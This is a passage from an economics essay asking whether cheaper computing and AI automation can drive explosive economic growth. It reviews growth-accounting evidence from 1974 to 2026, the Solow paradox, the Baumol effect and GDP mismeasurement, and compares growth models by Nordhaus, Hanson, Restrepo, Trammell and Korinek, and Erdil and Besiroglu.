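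If total production grows exponentially, Wright's law also predicts an exponential fall in cost over time, so past data often fit both laws. Their predictions differ when production growth changes. If total production of solar panels grows by 40% a year and costs fall by 20% with each doubling, panels get about 10% cheaper each year. If growth slows to 10% a year, as it must once panels supply much of the world's electricity, they get only about 3% cheaper each year, a slowdown that an extrapolation from time alone would miss.

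*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* finds that the two laws forecast about equally well, so past data give little reason to choose between them. Falling prices can also be a cause of growing production as well as a result of it, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* points out that simple experience curves leave out research, which can lower costs before a factory makes anything.

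If Wright's law is even roughly right, cheap computing will not be enough to make other goods improve as fast as computers. If a product's cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, that production would have to grow about 3.5-fold every year to match the recent 49% annual gain in the price-performance of AI chips. Demand for food or housing will not grow that fast, though demand for computing may well do so for a while.

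## How much cheaper computing has added to growth so far

Computing is part of the economy, so its progress adds to growth even if food, housing and medicine improve slowly. Economists have estimated how much this progress added over several decades of rapid improvement. Their estimates are the closest thing to a test of the fourth premise, that output follows.

### Why a small cost share means a small contribution

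Suppose businesses produce output Y from computers C, other capital K and labour L, with overall productivity A:

Y = A × F(C, K, L).

For small changes, the growth rate of output is

g_Y = g_A + e_C g_C + e_K g_K + e_L g_L,

where each g is a growth rate and e_C is the percentage by which output rises when businesses use 1% more computing. Nobody can observe e_C directly, but in a competitive market it equals something that accountants can estimate. A firm keeps renting computers until the last one adds just enough output to cover its rent, r. The extra output from one more computer is therefore r, and

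e_C = r × C / Y.

In a competitive market, computers' share of total income equals their share of total cost. An input's contribution to economic growth is therefore roughly its cost share times the growth rate of the input itself.

Suppose computers earn 4% of business income and a dollar buys 15% more computing each year. If firms keep spending the same amount, the computing they use also grows by 15% a year, which adds 0.04 × 15 = 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. That is a large contribution in an economy growing by 2% a year, but only a twenty-fifth of the rate at which computers improve.

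This gap would remain even with faster progress. If computing grew at 49% a year, Epoch AI's figure for recent AI chips, it would add about 1.6 percentage points to annual economic growth. (The simple rule gives 2.0, but it overstates the effect of large changes.) Computers would have to account for about 46% of all income for this rate to produce 20% economic growth on its own. If their share stayed at 4%, a thousand times as much computing would raise output by only 32%.

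Cheaper computing also adds to growth through productivity gains in the industries that produce it. When an industry becomes more productive, the economy's total factor productivity (TFP) rises in proportion to that industry's size. A country that imports its computers benefits from using them but doesn't get the TFP gain from producing them.

The rule assumes that firms pay for what they gain. If a retailer's computers also help suppliers, who pay nothing for them, the extra output counts as growth in A, and the estimate of computing's contribution is too low.

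### The Solow paradox and the revival of 1995–2004

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity had grown slowly since the early 1970s even though businesses were buying computers in large numbers, a puzzle economists call the Solow paradox.

In *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013), Byrne, Oliner and Sichel repeat Oliner and Sichel's 1994 answer that computers were still too small a part of the capital stock to contribute much to growth. The table gives their 2013 estimates for US businesses outside farming, in percentage points a year. Information technology (IT) here means computer hardware, software and communication equipment, plus semiconductors on the production side.

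| | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of labour productivity | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
| From using more and better IT | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| From higher productivity in making IT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Total from IT | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| From TFP growth in the rest of business | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

On these figures, IT provided about half of all productivity growth between 1974 and 1995. Productivity growth was slow in those years mainly because everything else contributed so little.

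Productivity growth then doubled. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) attributed about two-thirds of the speed-up between the first and second halves of the 1990s to IT. In the table, which covers longer periods, IT accounts for about half of the speed-up (0.73 of 1.50 percentage points).

Most of the remainder came from TFP growth in the rest of business, and computing may have contributed to that too. *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* (Stiroh 2001) traced virtually all of the acceleration to industries that produced IT or used it most intensively. *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf 2016) describes how companies reorganised their supply chains, from factory to shop, to cut stocks, waste and staff.

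Computing's contribution to growth has been far smaller than its rate of improvement, even by a very generous estimate. If all TFP growth in the rest of the business sector between 1995 and 2004 is attributed to IT, then IT added 2.4 percentage points a year to growth. By Nordhaus's index, the computation a dollar could buy grew by 84% a year over nearly the same period.

### Productivity slowed while chips kept improving

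After 2004, productivity growth fell back to its rate before the 1995–2004 revival. The slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis and affected about two-thirds of industries. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf calculate that if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace, US business output would have been $3 trillion, or 24%, higher by 2015. Chad Syverson independently proposed a similar calculation.

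Chips seem to have kept improving quickly, so a sudden halt in chip progress probably doesn't explain this. Using only each chip's launch price, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found that microprocessor prices fell by 36% a year from 2006 to 2011. Intel's chips also became about 30% faster each year between 2001 and 2012 on tests based on ordinary users' tasks, though this was slower than in the 1990s. The official price index for microprocessors fell by about 50% a year until 2007 but hardly at all in 2012. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel thought the index was misleading because Intel had stopped cutting the list prices of older chips when better ones came out, and was probably selling the old ones at a discount.

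So productivity growth halved while chips went on improving quickly. This is awkward for anyone who expects output to follow computing.

One likely reason is that reorganising a supply chain raises productivity only once, so companies that had already done it gained less from better computers alone. Another is that much of the manufacturing of computers and communication equipment moved abroad. These products made up 2.9% of the value US businesses produced in the late 1990s but only 0.5% in 2014, so rising productivity in making them added much less to US growth.

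In 2013, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel expected labour productivity to grow by 1.8% a year in the long run. They also calculated an optimistic case in which semiconductor prices fall 6 percentage points a year faster, with smaller speed-ups elsewhere in IT, and growth reaches 2.5%. Higher productivity in making IT directly supplies only 0.08 points of that gain. Another 0.27 points come from a spillover that they assumed rather than measured, in which better IT makes the rest of the economy more innovative. The remainder comes from the extra investment that these improvements encourage.

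### Computers' share of income

The growth-accounting rule uses an input's cost share in a given year, but that share can change. If the share of a fast-improving input rises steadily, that input eventually accounts for most growth.

Jones and Tonetti report that IT's share of US private business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0%. Businesses use far more computing than in 2000 but spend a smaller share of their income on it. Jones and Tonetti take this as a sign that computing and other inputs are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1.

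When σ is constant, computers' share of income is proportional to

(effective computing / output)^((σ − 1)/σ).

If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so more computing means a smaller share. In an accounting office where people must still check every result and talk to every client, the first computers are worth a lot. A thousand times as much computing is worth little more, so the office will buy it only if the price collapses.

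The fall in the share suggests only weak complementarity, however. The contributions in the table suggest that IT in use grew about 8% a year faster than output after 2004. Over 24 years, that gap compounds to a 6.3-fold rise in IT relative to output. Combined with a fall in the share from 4.3% to 3.0%, this implies that σ is about 0.84. The estimate is closer to 1 if computing grew faster. If official statistics miss much of the improvement and the gap was really 40% a year, for example, σ is about 0.96.

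Jones and Tonetti use a much lower elasticity between tasks, σ = 0.5. At that value, and with no new uses for computers, the 6.3-fold rise would have cut the share to about 0.7%. In their kind of model, better machines lower the share, but automation raises it again as businesses give machines more tasks. The fall from 4.3% to 3.0% is the net result.

Slower price falls could also have reduced the share. Statisticians estimate the annual income from a type of capital, before tax adjustments, as

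income = (R + δ − π) × value of the stock,

where R is the net rate of return, δ is depreciation and π is the expected yearly change in price. A computer loses value while a firm owns it, so it has to earn enough to cover the loss. Take R as 6% and δ as 30%. If prices fall by 6% a year, $100 of equipment must earn $42 a year. If they fall by 1%, it must earn only $37. Those were the official rates of decline for IT prices during the boom and after 2004. On these assumptions, slower price falls account for about a third of the drop in the share, whatever the value of σ.

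The size of the drop also depends on the starting date. The peak of 4.3% came during the dot-com boom, when companies bought a lot of equipment they turned out not to need. Measured from 3.7%, the drop is about half as large. Some computing power is also now inside navigation systems and medical devices, which Byrne, Oliner and Sichel note are outside their definition of IT.

Nordhaus estimated elasticities for separate types of equipment from changes in their prices and in their shares of the capital stock. For computers, the estimate fell from 1.33 in 1965–1989 to 1.05 in 1989–2000 and 0.60 in 2000–2015. For software, it was still 1.25 in 2000–2015. The method is fragile. It gives an elasticity of 387 for research and development in the 1990s, presumably because it divides by the change in relative price, which was close to zero. Still, both approaches suggest that computer hardware became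 a complement after 2000, though Nordhaus's estimates don't settle whether software did.

### Whether the AI boom has reversed the fall

Juniewicz estimates in Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (2026) that computing infrastructure took about 1.5% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from an average of 0.7% between 2015 and 2022. AI spending accounts for roughly 0.8% of GDP if all spending on computers above its earlier trend is for AI. Investment in information processing equipment rose 25%, from $501 billion in 2024 to $627 billion in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2026) series.

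These figures measure what companies spend on equipment in a year, whereas the income share measures what the whole stock of equipment earns. The two are connected because equipment has to earn back its cost over its lifetime. If companies keep spending the extra 0.8% of GDP every year and the equipment only breaks even, computers' income will eventually rise by about 0.8% of GDP. Private businesses produce roughly three-quarters of GDP, so that is about 1.1% of their output. The income share would rise from 3.0% to about 4.1%, close to its peak in 2000.

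This estimate is a little too high because some of the money pays for buildings, but it will be too low if spending keeps growing. The boom has therefore probably started to reverse the fall and could take the share to a record. It will take time to confirm this with official figures, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) does not have capital input by asset type for the most recent year.

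A higher official share would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because statisticians do not observe the income from computers directly. They estimate it with the formula above, using the value of the stock and a rate of return that they calculate for business capital in general. If companies filled data centres with chips that nobody used, the measured share would still rise.

Computing's contribution to growth is weighted by its share of income. Even at a record share of 5%, computing that grew by 49% a year would add only about 2 percentage points to economic growth. That would still roughly double the US economy's usual growth per person.

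### The Baumol effect

Growth also depends on what people buy. In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied the finances of the performing arts. A string quartet still needs four musicians, as it did in 1800, but their pay has to keep up with wages in industries where productivity has risen enormously. Concerts therefore get more expensive relative to factory goods. If people keep buying them anyway, slow-improving services take up a growing share of spending and pull average growth down. This is called the Baumol effect, or Baumol's cost disease.

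If fast-improving and slow-improving goods are substitutes, the effect works in reverse and growth rises. Nordhaus calls this "Baumol's cost euphoria".

To see which has happened, Nordhaus used US data that go back to 1929 and divide consumption into 89 categories. For each period, he compared the change in a category's relative price with the change in its share of spending. In general, categories that became cheaper lost share, but the strength of this pattern varied a lot between periods. Between 1948 and 1969, a 10% fall in relative price went with a fall of about 9% in the share, so people bought hardly any more of the cheaper goods. Between 1969 and 1990, the share barely changed when the relative price fell.

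Nordhaus estimates the overall drag on consumption growth at about 0.1 percentage points a year. After 20 years, that leaves consumption about 2% lower than it would otherwise be.

Digital goods are a partial exception. Six categories, including telecommunications, internet services and information equipment, together gained share in every period even as their prices fell. But Nordhaus found no consistent evidence within the group that lower prices caused the gain. Rising incomes or new products could also explain it.

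Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf reached a similar conclusion from industry data. They recalculated TFP growth as if every industry had kept its 1987 share of the economy, and the result was almost the same as actual growth. The share of industries whose output is hard to measure, mostly services, had risen by about 10 percentage points by 2013. TFP growth in these industries was about zero, compared with 2% a year elsewhere, which suggests the shift was reducing annual TFP growth by 0.2 percentage points by the end of the period. The actual reduction was smaller, partly because activity also shifted towards the faster-improving industries within each group.

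The Baumol effect therefore explains little of the gap so far between rapid progress in computing and slower economic growth. It could matter more if AI made productivity grow much faster in some industries than in others, because the drag on growth depends on both the size of that difference and how quickly spending shifts between industries.

### Whether GDP misses the gains

Kurzweil claims that GDP misses most of the value of digital products. In a passage that FAI quotes, he gives the example of the IBM 7094 he used as a student, which MIT bought in 1963 for about $3.1 million, or $30 million in 2023 dollars. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times as powerful, yet it adds only a few hundred dollars to economic activity.

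This example is weaker evidence than it seems. Real GDP already accounts for improvements in computers to the extent that price indexes adjust for quality. And nobody would pay $30 million for a smartphone, let alone hundreds of thousands of times that. FAI gives a simpler explanation, which is that each further increase in computing power is worth less to its buyer than the one before.

Kurzweil's argument is stronger for free services. GDP leaves out consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. To estimate this surplus for Facebook, he values users' time at the minimum wage. About 186 million American adults using it for 35 minutes a day gives $287 billion for 2020. His estimate for all social media is more than $1 trillion a year, compared with $36 billion of advertising revenue.

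The method is crude because, without Facebook, users would spend those 35 minutes on something else they enjoy, perhaps nearly as much. Their surplus from Facebook is only the difference. But if the trillion-dollar figure is right, including it would add about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, since it equals about 5% of US GDP at the time and built up over some 15 years.

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf cite a more careful estimate with almost the same result. Erik Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh found that free digital services created an average of $25.2 billion in additional surplus each year from 2002 to 2011, equivalent to about 0.3 points of growth. After ten years this adds up to around $250 billion a year, about a twelfth of the $3 trillion of output lost to the slowdown.

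Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued more broadly that statisticians lack good ways to measure what Silicon Valley produces. For example, a phone camera that costs about $20 to make takes pictures as good as a separate camera that costs $100 or more, and Varian estimates that people take 20 times as many photos as before. Nordhaus accepts that such gains are real and estimates that the gain from photography was worth roughly $25 billion in 2015. He also confirmed with the Bureau of Labor Statistics that, as of 2016, it made no explicit quality adjustment for mobile phones.

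Nordhaus doubts that the gains from IT missing from official statistics are large enough to matter. Businesses bought 77% of the IT sold in the US in 2002. If better computers let an airline fly more passengers with the same staff and planes, its measured productivity rises even if statisticians underestimate how much the computers improved. Improvements can go unrecorded in the IT that consumers buy, which comes to about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus assumes, as an upper bound, that statisticians underestimate productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year. His 2017 draft puts the effect on total growth at 0.025 percentage points, but 2.5% of 10 points is 0.25 points. The corrected figure is too large to dismiss, though it is only about a seventh of the slowdown after 2004.

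As his airline example suggests, if IT were improving much faster than the statistics show, TFP should have accelerated in the industries that use it. In data for 1987 to 2014, only computers and electronics stood out, with TFP growth of 8% a year. Nordhaus found no general acceleration elsewhere.

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf point out that measurement errors can explain a slowdown only if the errors have grown. Large errors are not new. For example, video recorders and mobile phones entered the US consumer price index about ten years after they went on sale, when their prices had already fallen by around 80%.

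They therefore applied the same corrections to both periods, using better price indexes for computers, communication equipment, specialised equipment and software, and a broader measure of investment in intangible assets. The corrections add 0.49 percentage points to annual productivity growth in 1995–2004 but only 0.18 points in 2004–2014, which makes the slowdown larger. The errors mattered more in the earlier period because the US still made much of its own equipment. Even if software prices fell 5 percentage points a year faster than the official figures show, but only after 2004, annual productivity growth in the later period would be just 0.1 points higher.

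Together these replies are convincing about the slowdown, but less so about the level of growth, which official figures probably understate in every period. Even with an extra few tenths of a percentage point a year, though, output would still grow far more slowly than computing.

### Better off without higher output

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf argue that most of the value of free services should stay out of GDP. When a family buys a football, the ball counts in GDP but the afternoon they spend playing with it does not, even though that is why they bought it. An evening on YouTube is similar because its main input is the viewer's own time. Counting advertising-funded media as household consumption would raise the level of GDP by about 0.5% but hardly change its growth.

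Better technology can shrink the market economy. Tax software replaces tax preparers, and free messaging apps replace paid phone calls. If AI offers free advice and teaching, the same could happen on a much larger scale.

Suppose a patient who used to pay $150 for a consultation gets an equally good answer from a free chatbot and spends the $150 on restaurant meals. The patient gains $150 worth of meals. Total spending doesn't change, and tax revenue stays about the same. Real GDP rises only if statisticians treat the chatbot's answer as the same service at a price of zero.

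FAI suggests that such gains could enter GDP if companies used personal data to charge each customer close to what the service is worth to them. Governments could then tax the revenue, but much of the benefit would pass from the users to the companies.

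## Growth when computing can replace labour

Computing has added little to growth because it earns a small share of income, recently about 3% in US private business. Workers earn most of the rest. If computers could also do workers' jobs, computing's share could rise towards 100%, and firms could expand the workforce by building machines. In several growth models economists have built of this scenario, growth usually ends up far above 2% a year, but the models differ on whether it then keeps rising and on what happens to wages.

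### Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus assumes that the economy has two inputs. One is labour, L, which grows slowly or stays constant. The other is information capital, K, which firms can buy with part of the economy's output. Output is

Y = F(AK, L),

where A is the productivity of information capital. People save a constant fraction s of output and invest it, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year:

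dK/dt = sY − δK.

If α is capital's share of income, output grows at the rate

g_Y = α(g_A + g_K) + (1 − α)g_L.

The growth-accounting rule still applies, but α can now change a great deal. Effective computing (AK) grows faster than labour, and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, determines how α changes.

If σ is below 1, capital's share shrinks towards zero as computing becomes abundant. Output then grows only as fast as labour, so output per worker stops growing however quickly computers improve.

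If σ is exactly 1, capital's share stays constant, and growth per worker settles at g_A × α/(1 − α). With a capital share of one-third and A growing by 10% a year, that is 5% a year.

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is above 1, capital's share of income rises towards one. Growth speeds up because computing accounts for more of total output and the extra output pays for more computing.

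Nordhaus simulated this last case with constant labour, σ = 1.25 and A growing by 10% a year, roughly how fast computers were then getting cheaper relative to other consumer goods. Growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes about 80%, and it exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. The rate of technical progress stays constant throughout. If effective capital grows more slowly, the same thing happens much later.

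Workers grow much richer in this simulation even though their share of income falls towards zero. When all technical progress is in capital, wages rise in proportion to (Y/L)^(1/σ), or (Y/L)^0.8 here. If output per worker rises a thousandfold, wages rise about 250-fold and labour's share falls to a quarter of what it was. Machines are imperfect substitutes for people at σ = 1.25, so a person's work becomes more valuable as machines become more plentiful.

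Some workers might not gain. Nordhaus also considers an economy in which computers can replace unskilled workers perfectly but skilled workers only partly. Unskilled wages then fall along with the price of computers, while skilled wages rise sharply. He compares the unskilled workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once and earned a premium until adding machines arrived. If computers replaced doctors and professors instead, they would move into less skilled jobs and wages would become more equal.

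Nordhaus puts every input other than information capital into L, including land, energy and ordinary machinery. Growth can therefore accelerate in his model only if computing is a good substitute for these inputs as well as for labour, which is a strong assumption.

### When output depends only on machines

As capital's share approaches one, labour stops mattering for growth and output becomes

Y = AK.

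Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people save a share s of output, they invest sAK each year, so ignoring depreciation, the capital stock K grows at the rate sA. For example, if machines produce 30% of their own cost each year and people save 20% of output, growth is 6% a year. Growth stays at 6% as long as A and s are constant, so it is exponential but doesn't accelerate.

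If A rises at rate h, output grows at the rate

g_Y = h + sA.

The growth rate keeps rising because A keeps rising. The four premises lack this feedback loop. Aghion and colleagues call this kind of acceleration a Type I explosion, because growth never becomes infinite in finite time.

Nordhaus's formula also assumes that progress improves machines already in use, as a software update can. If only new machines are better, as with gains in price-performance, h drops out of the formula and the growth rate is sA. In the table, sA starts at 6%, and h is 10% where A rises.

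| | Growth in year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Output after 20 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 6% | 6% | 6% | 3.3 |
| A rises, new machines only | 6% | 16% | 44% | 46 |
| A rises, all machines | 16% | 26% | 54% | 340 |

(These are continuous rates. At 54%, output would grow by 72% over a full year.)

People might save less as they get richer, which would slow this process, but Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions about preferences the saving rate can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. The interest rate equals A, so the return on saving keeps rising. The acceleration would stop only if saving collapsed because people became ever less willing to postpone spending as their incomes grew.

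Machines might not have to replace workers everywhere, either. Trammell and Korinek describe another case in which machines build other machines without labour, but making consumer goods still requires labour, with σ equal to 1. If capital has a one-third share in making consumer goods and the stock of machines grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by 10% a year and labour keeps its two-thirds share. This result depends on σ being exactly 1, and if σ is lower, labour eventually holds consumption back.

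### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), distinguishes computers that help workers from computers that replace them. With the values he calls conservative, output is

Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02.

A is now the general level of technology, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. Labour is L = H + U, where H is people and U is machines intelligent enough to do their jobs. At first these machines cost more than workers, so nobody builds them and U is zero. Computer prices halve every two years, a continuously compounded decline of 34.7% a year, until the intelligent machines become competitive with workers.

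With general technology improving by 1% a year and population growing by 1.5%, growth before machine intelligence is

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%.

Afterwards it is

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%.

Computers take over labour's exponent of 0.25, so their falling price has over 13 times as much weight as before. The denominator of the growth rate also shrinks, because firms can use extra output to buy more machines but not more people. With both changes, world output doubles every 18 months.

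Output growth of 45%, or 57% a year in ordinary annual terms, is somewhat faster than growth in the number of computers a dollar buys, which is 41% a year. The stock of computers grows faster than either, about 2.2-fold a year, because people spend more on them each year and each dollar buys more of them.

The growth rate is constant because Hanson chose diminishing returns to rule out acceleration. The three exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. The growth rate is very sensitive to these exponents. When Hanson raises them by 20% and lowers general technical progress to keep earlier growth the same, output doubles in less than six months after machines take over. Trammell and Korinek use a similar model in which land has a fixed 5% share of income and all other inputs can grow through investment. Automation then multiplies long-run growth by more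 than ten, but the growth rate again ends up constant.

Demand for human service makes less difference. If people still want humans to do some jobs, such as waiting tables or nursing, so that labour's exponent falls to 0.05 instead of zero, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

In reality, machines would take over jobs gradually, and Hanson's second model allows for this by ranking jobs by how much better people are at them than machines. Suppose this advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of jobs to three-quarters in four years. The example assumes this extraordinary growth rate, so it shows that a fast transition is consistent with fast growth but doesn't explain what would start that growth.

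### Restrepo's bottleneck work

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, begins with individual kinds of work. The amount done of each kind is

human labour + (computing used / computing needed per unit of work).

Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing. Some jobs might need so much computing that hiring people remains cheaper for a long time.

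Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it. Restrepo's examples include feeding people, producing energy and maintaining infrastructure. All other work is supplementary. The economy can keep growing while the amount and value of this work stay limited, which Restrepo thinks may be true of the arts, hospitality and customer support.

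Computers eventually do all bottleneck work, however much computing it takes. Suppose only people maintained power lines while computing expanded everything else. An extra hour of maintenance would become more and more valuable, until using computers for it was worthwhile even if it took a million times as much computing as bookkeeping. Supplementary work never becomes that valuable, so some of it may remain solely human work.

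If all work is a bottleneck, output then becomes

Y = A × (Q + the computing equivalent of all workers),

where Q is the economy's total computing resources and A is how much output a unit of computing produces. Each worker counts as the computing needed to replace that worker. If machines supply nine times as much as all workers together, labour earns 10% of income. At 99 times as much it earns 1%. Workers' contribution stays fixed while Q grows, so output ends up growing at the same rate as Q. With supplementary work the formula has an extra term, but growth is the same.

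Growth in Q may continue for a long time before this result applies. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if software matched the brain's efficiency and the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. The stock of these chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that rate, it could run as many virtual researchers as there are workers in the US, about 165 million, in about three and a half years. If the stock grew only at the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured for price-performance, this would take seven years. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the first estimate rises by almost three years and the second by nearly six.

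### More computers or cheaper computers

The stock of computing can grow because each dollar buys more or because people spend more. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 survey of the arguments, contains a model in which greater spending is enough for output to grow by more than 30% a year, even with constant hardware prices and no improvement in technology.

Output in this model depends on workers, with an exponent of 0.7, and on other capital, with an exponent of 0.3. AI systems count as workers, so investment can increase both. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the hardware and electricity to match one human brain cost about $15,000. At that cost, an AI worker that produces as much as an average American would pay for itself very quickly. If people save 20% of output, a common rate in Western countries, growth reaches 30%.

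In the model, growth is proportional to

s / c^0.7,

where s is the saving rate and c is the cost of an AI worker. Halving that cost raises growth by about 60%, for instance from 30% to 49%. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, c is $150,000 and growth is only about 6%. Robots would make a similar difference. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots at about $100,000 each but leave them out of the calculation. If every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 7%.

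Falling hardware prices would therefore turn fast growth into accelerating growth. Restrepo's model does not capture this effect because it takes the growth of Q as given. Suppose a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, the economy spends a fixed share of output on it, and output also grows by 49% a year. Purchases of new computing then grow 2.2-fold a year (1.49 × 1.49), and in time so does the stock. But output grows as fast as the stock, so it must be growing by more than 49%. No constant growth rate fits these assumptions, so the growth rate keeps rising until something else limits it.

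Restrepo's model therefore gives constant growth only if computing stops getting cheaper relative to other output or people spend a shrinking share of output on it. In Hanson's model, growth stays constant while computing prices fall because of diminishing returns. Price-performance alone does not determine the economy's growth rate in any of these models.

History offers some support for the idea that growth speeds up when the workforce can expand with output. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* points out that for most of the past 10,000 years, higher output supported more people, who produced more output and ideas. Growth accelerated over that period. In the late nineteenth century, richer families began to have fewer children, which broke the link between output and the size of the workforce, and growth in leading economies steadied. AI workers would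 restore that link, since investors would build more of them whenever it was profitable.

Erdil and Besiroglu raise an objection to drawing strong conclusions from this. Doubling the human population may double world output without making anyone richer, because twice as many people would share it. AI workers do not consume the extra output, so consumption per person would have to rise greatly. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that this is possible to some extent without new technology, since raising everyone to the living standards of the richest people would multiply output many times. Beyond that point, growth would probably require new and better products.

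### What the models assume

| Model | What machines can do | Physical work | Saving | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, σ above 1 | Replace labour, but imperfectly | Part of labour, so computing can replace it too | Constant share of output | Rises without limit |
| Hanson | Any human job | Machine workers, bodies included, get cheaper as fast as computers | Enough to keep the interest rate constant | Constant, about 45% |
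| Restrepo | Any human job, given enough computing | Computing resources include the energy for it | No saving decision; computing grows at a given rate | Same as the growth of computing |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, constant prices | The work of an average US worker | Cost of robots left out | About 20% of output | Constant, about 30% |

All of these models require machines that can do physical as well as cognitive work, whereas AGI in Trammell and Korinek's sense covers only cognitive tasks. If machines could not lay bricks or repair pipes, output would still depend on human labour.

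The models treat physical work generously, but robots don't have to get cheaper as fast as chips to replace workers. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, a robot that can do everything a worker does has a fixed price. Rising wages alone eventually make it worth buying. Firms start to build robots once one costs less than

(capital per worker) × (labour's share / capital's share).

Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion, or about $420,000 per worker. With labour's share of income at 70%, a robot that lasts as long as other capital would replace a worker once its price fell below about $1 million. At 2% growth, that threshold doubles every 35 years. On this reasoning, a robot that never got cheaper would still eventually replace people, provided that engineers could build it.

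Wages also differ between the models. In Hanson's model, once machines can do any job, a worker can't earn more than a machine costs to rent, so wages halve every two years along with computer prices. People could still prosper if they owned a constant share of the capital. In Restrepo's model, wages and the rent for a unit of computing each settle at a fixed amount of output. Total wages are at least as high as before AGI, because workers could keep producing among themselves as before. This argument fails if machines compete with workers for land or other scarce resources.

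In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI capital lowers labour's share of income if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour (σ) is above 1, but it lowers wages only if σ is above about 3. Between those values, wages rise while labour's share falls, as in Nordhaus's simulation.

### Whether past estimates of σ matter

Growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates only if σ is above 1. In the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, which criticises an earlier draft of the paper, Hanson notes that the best estimates put σ between labour and capital below 1. The data, he says, also contradict four of Nordhaus's six predictions. He adds that many other models of a singularity are possible, and asks whether anyone can find a simple one that fits the data better.

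The evidence on σ is less clear than Hanson suggests. The studies that Nordhaus reviews include an estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing and one of about 1.25 from international data. Trammell and Korinek, relying on a later review, conclude that σ is at most 1. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the US.

Estimates of σ differ partly because economists can't observe technical progress in capital and labour separately. Since the 1960s, US businesses have used more capital per worker, and capital's share of income has risen. This could mean that σ is above 1, or that σ is below 1 and technology has shifted in capital's favour. Nordhaus's estimate for 1965 to 2014 is 1.19 if he assumes no such shift and 0.83 if he allows for a steady one. The same data can therefore place σ on either side of 1, the threshold between stagnation and explosive growth.

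Even a precise estimate of σ might be of little use for predicting the effects of AGI, because past σ describes how readily firms replaced workers with looms, trucks and spreadsheets, which could each do only some of a worker's tasks. Hanson gives the example of horses, which carriages made more useful and cars later replaced. Measuring σ between horses and vehicles in the age of carriages would have shown that they were complements, but it would not have helped predict the effect of cars.

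Trammell and Korinek make the same point with a formal task-based model. Capital and labour are complements in the model as long as only people can do some essential tasks, and they become perfect substitutes once machines can do every task. This change may not come until the last tasks are automated, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, can be below 1 today and infinite later.

It is also unclear whether a single σ means much even now. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) argues that total capital lumps together too many different things to show how easily AI can replace labour. It describes research that matched particular machines to the occupations that use them, and so could explain why the number of typists fell while other clerical jobs grew. Models with one σ for all occupations miss such patterns. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) adds that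 σ may not be a stable property of the economy.

These are good reasons not to use past estimates as evidence against fast growth after AGI, but they also remove the main empirical check on the models. If σ can jump from below 1 to infinity, the forecast depends on when machines will be able to do every task at a competitive price, and growth models take that date as an input. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but they warn that this estimate relies on applying economic models far outside their tested range.

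Nordhaus doubts that machines will cover every task soon. They would have to lay hands on patients, read bedtime stories to children and choose presidential candidates, as well as calculate and play chess. His second reason is that new tasks keep appearing while machines learn the old ones. Restrepo answers the first point by arguing that enough computing could make up for the lack of a human touch. A patient might prefer a human doctor, but few parents would refuse a much better machine diagnosis for a sick child. Trammell and Korinek answer the second by arguing that people have a limited set of mental and physical abilities, so machines that matched all of them could do any new task a person could.

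Neither answer shows that machines will reach that point soon or cheaply. Until they do, people will still do some essential work, and the low estimates of σ will remain a reasonable guide to how much growth abundant computing can bring.

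## What happens when AI does the research that improves computing

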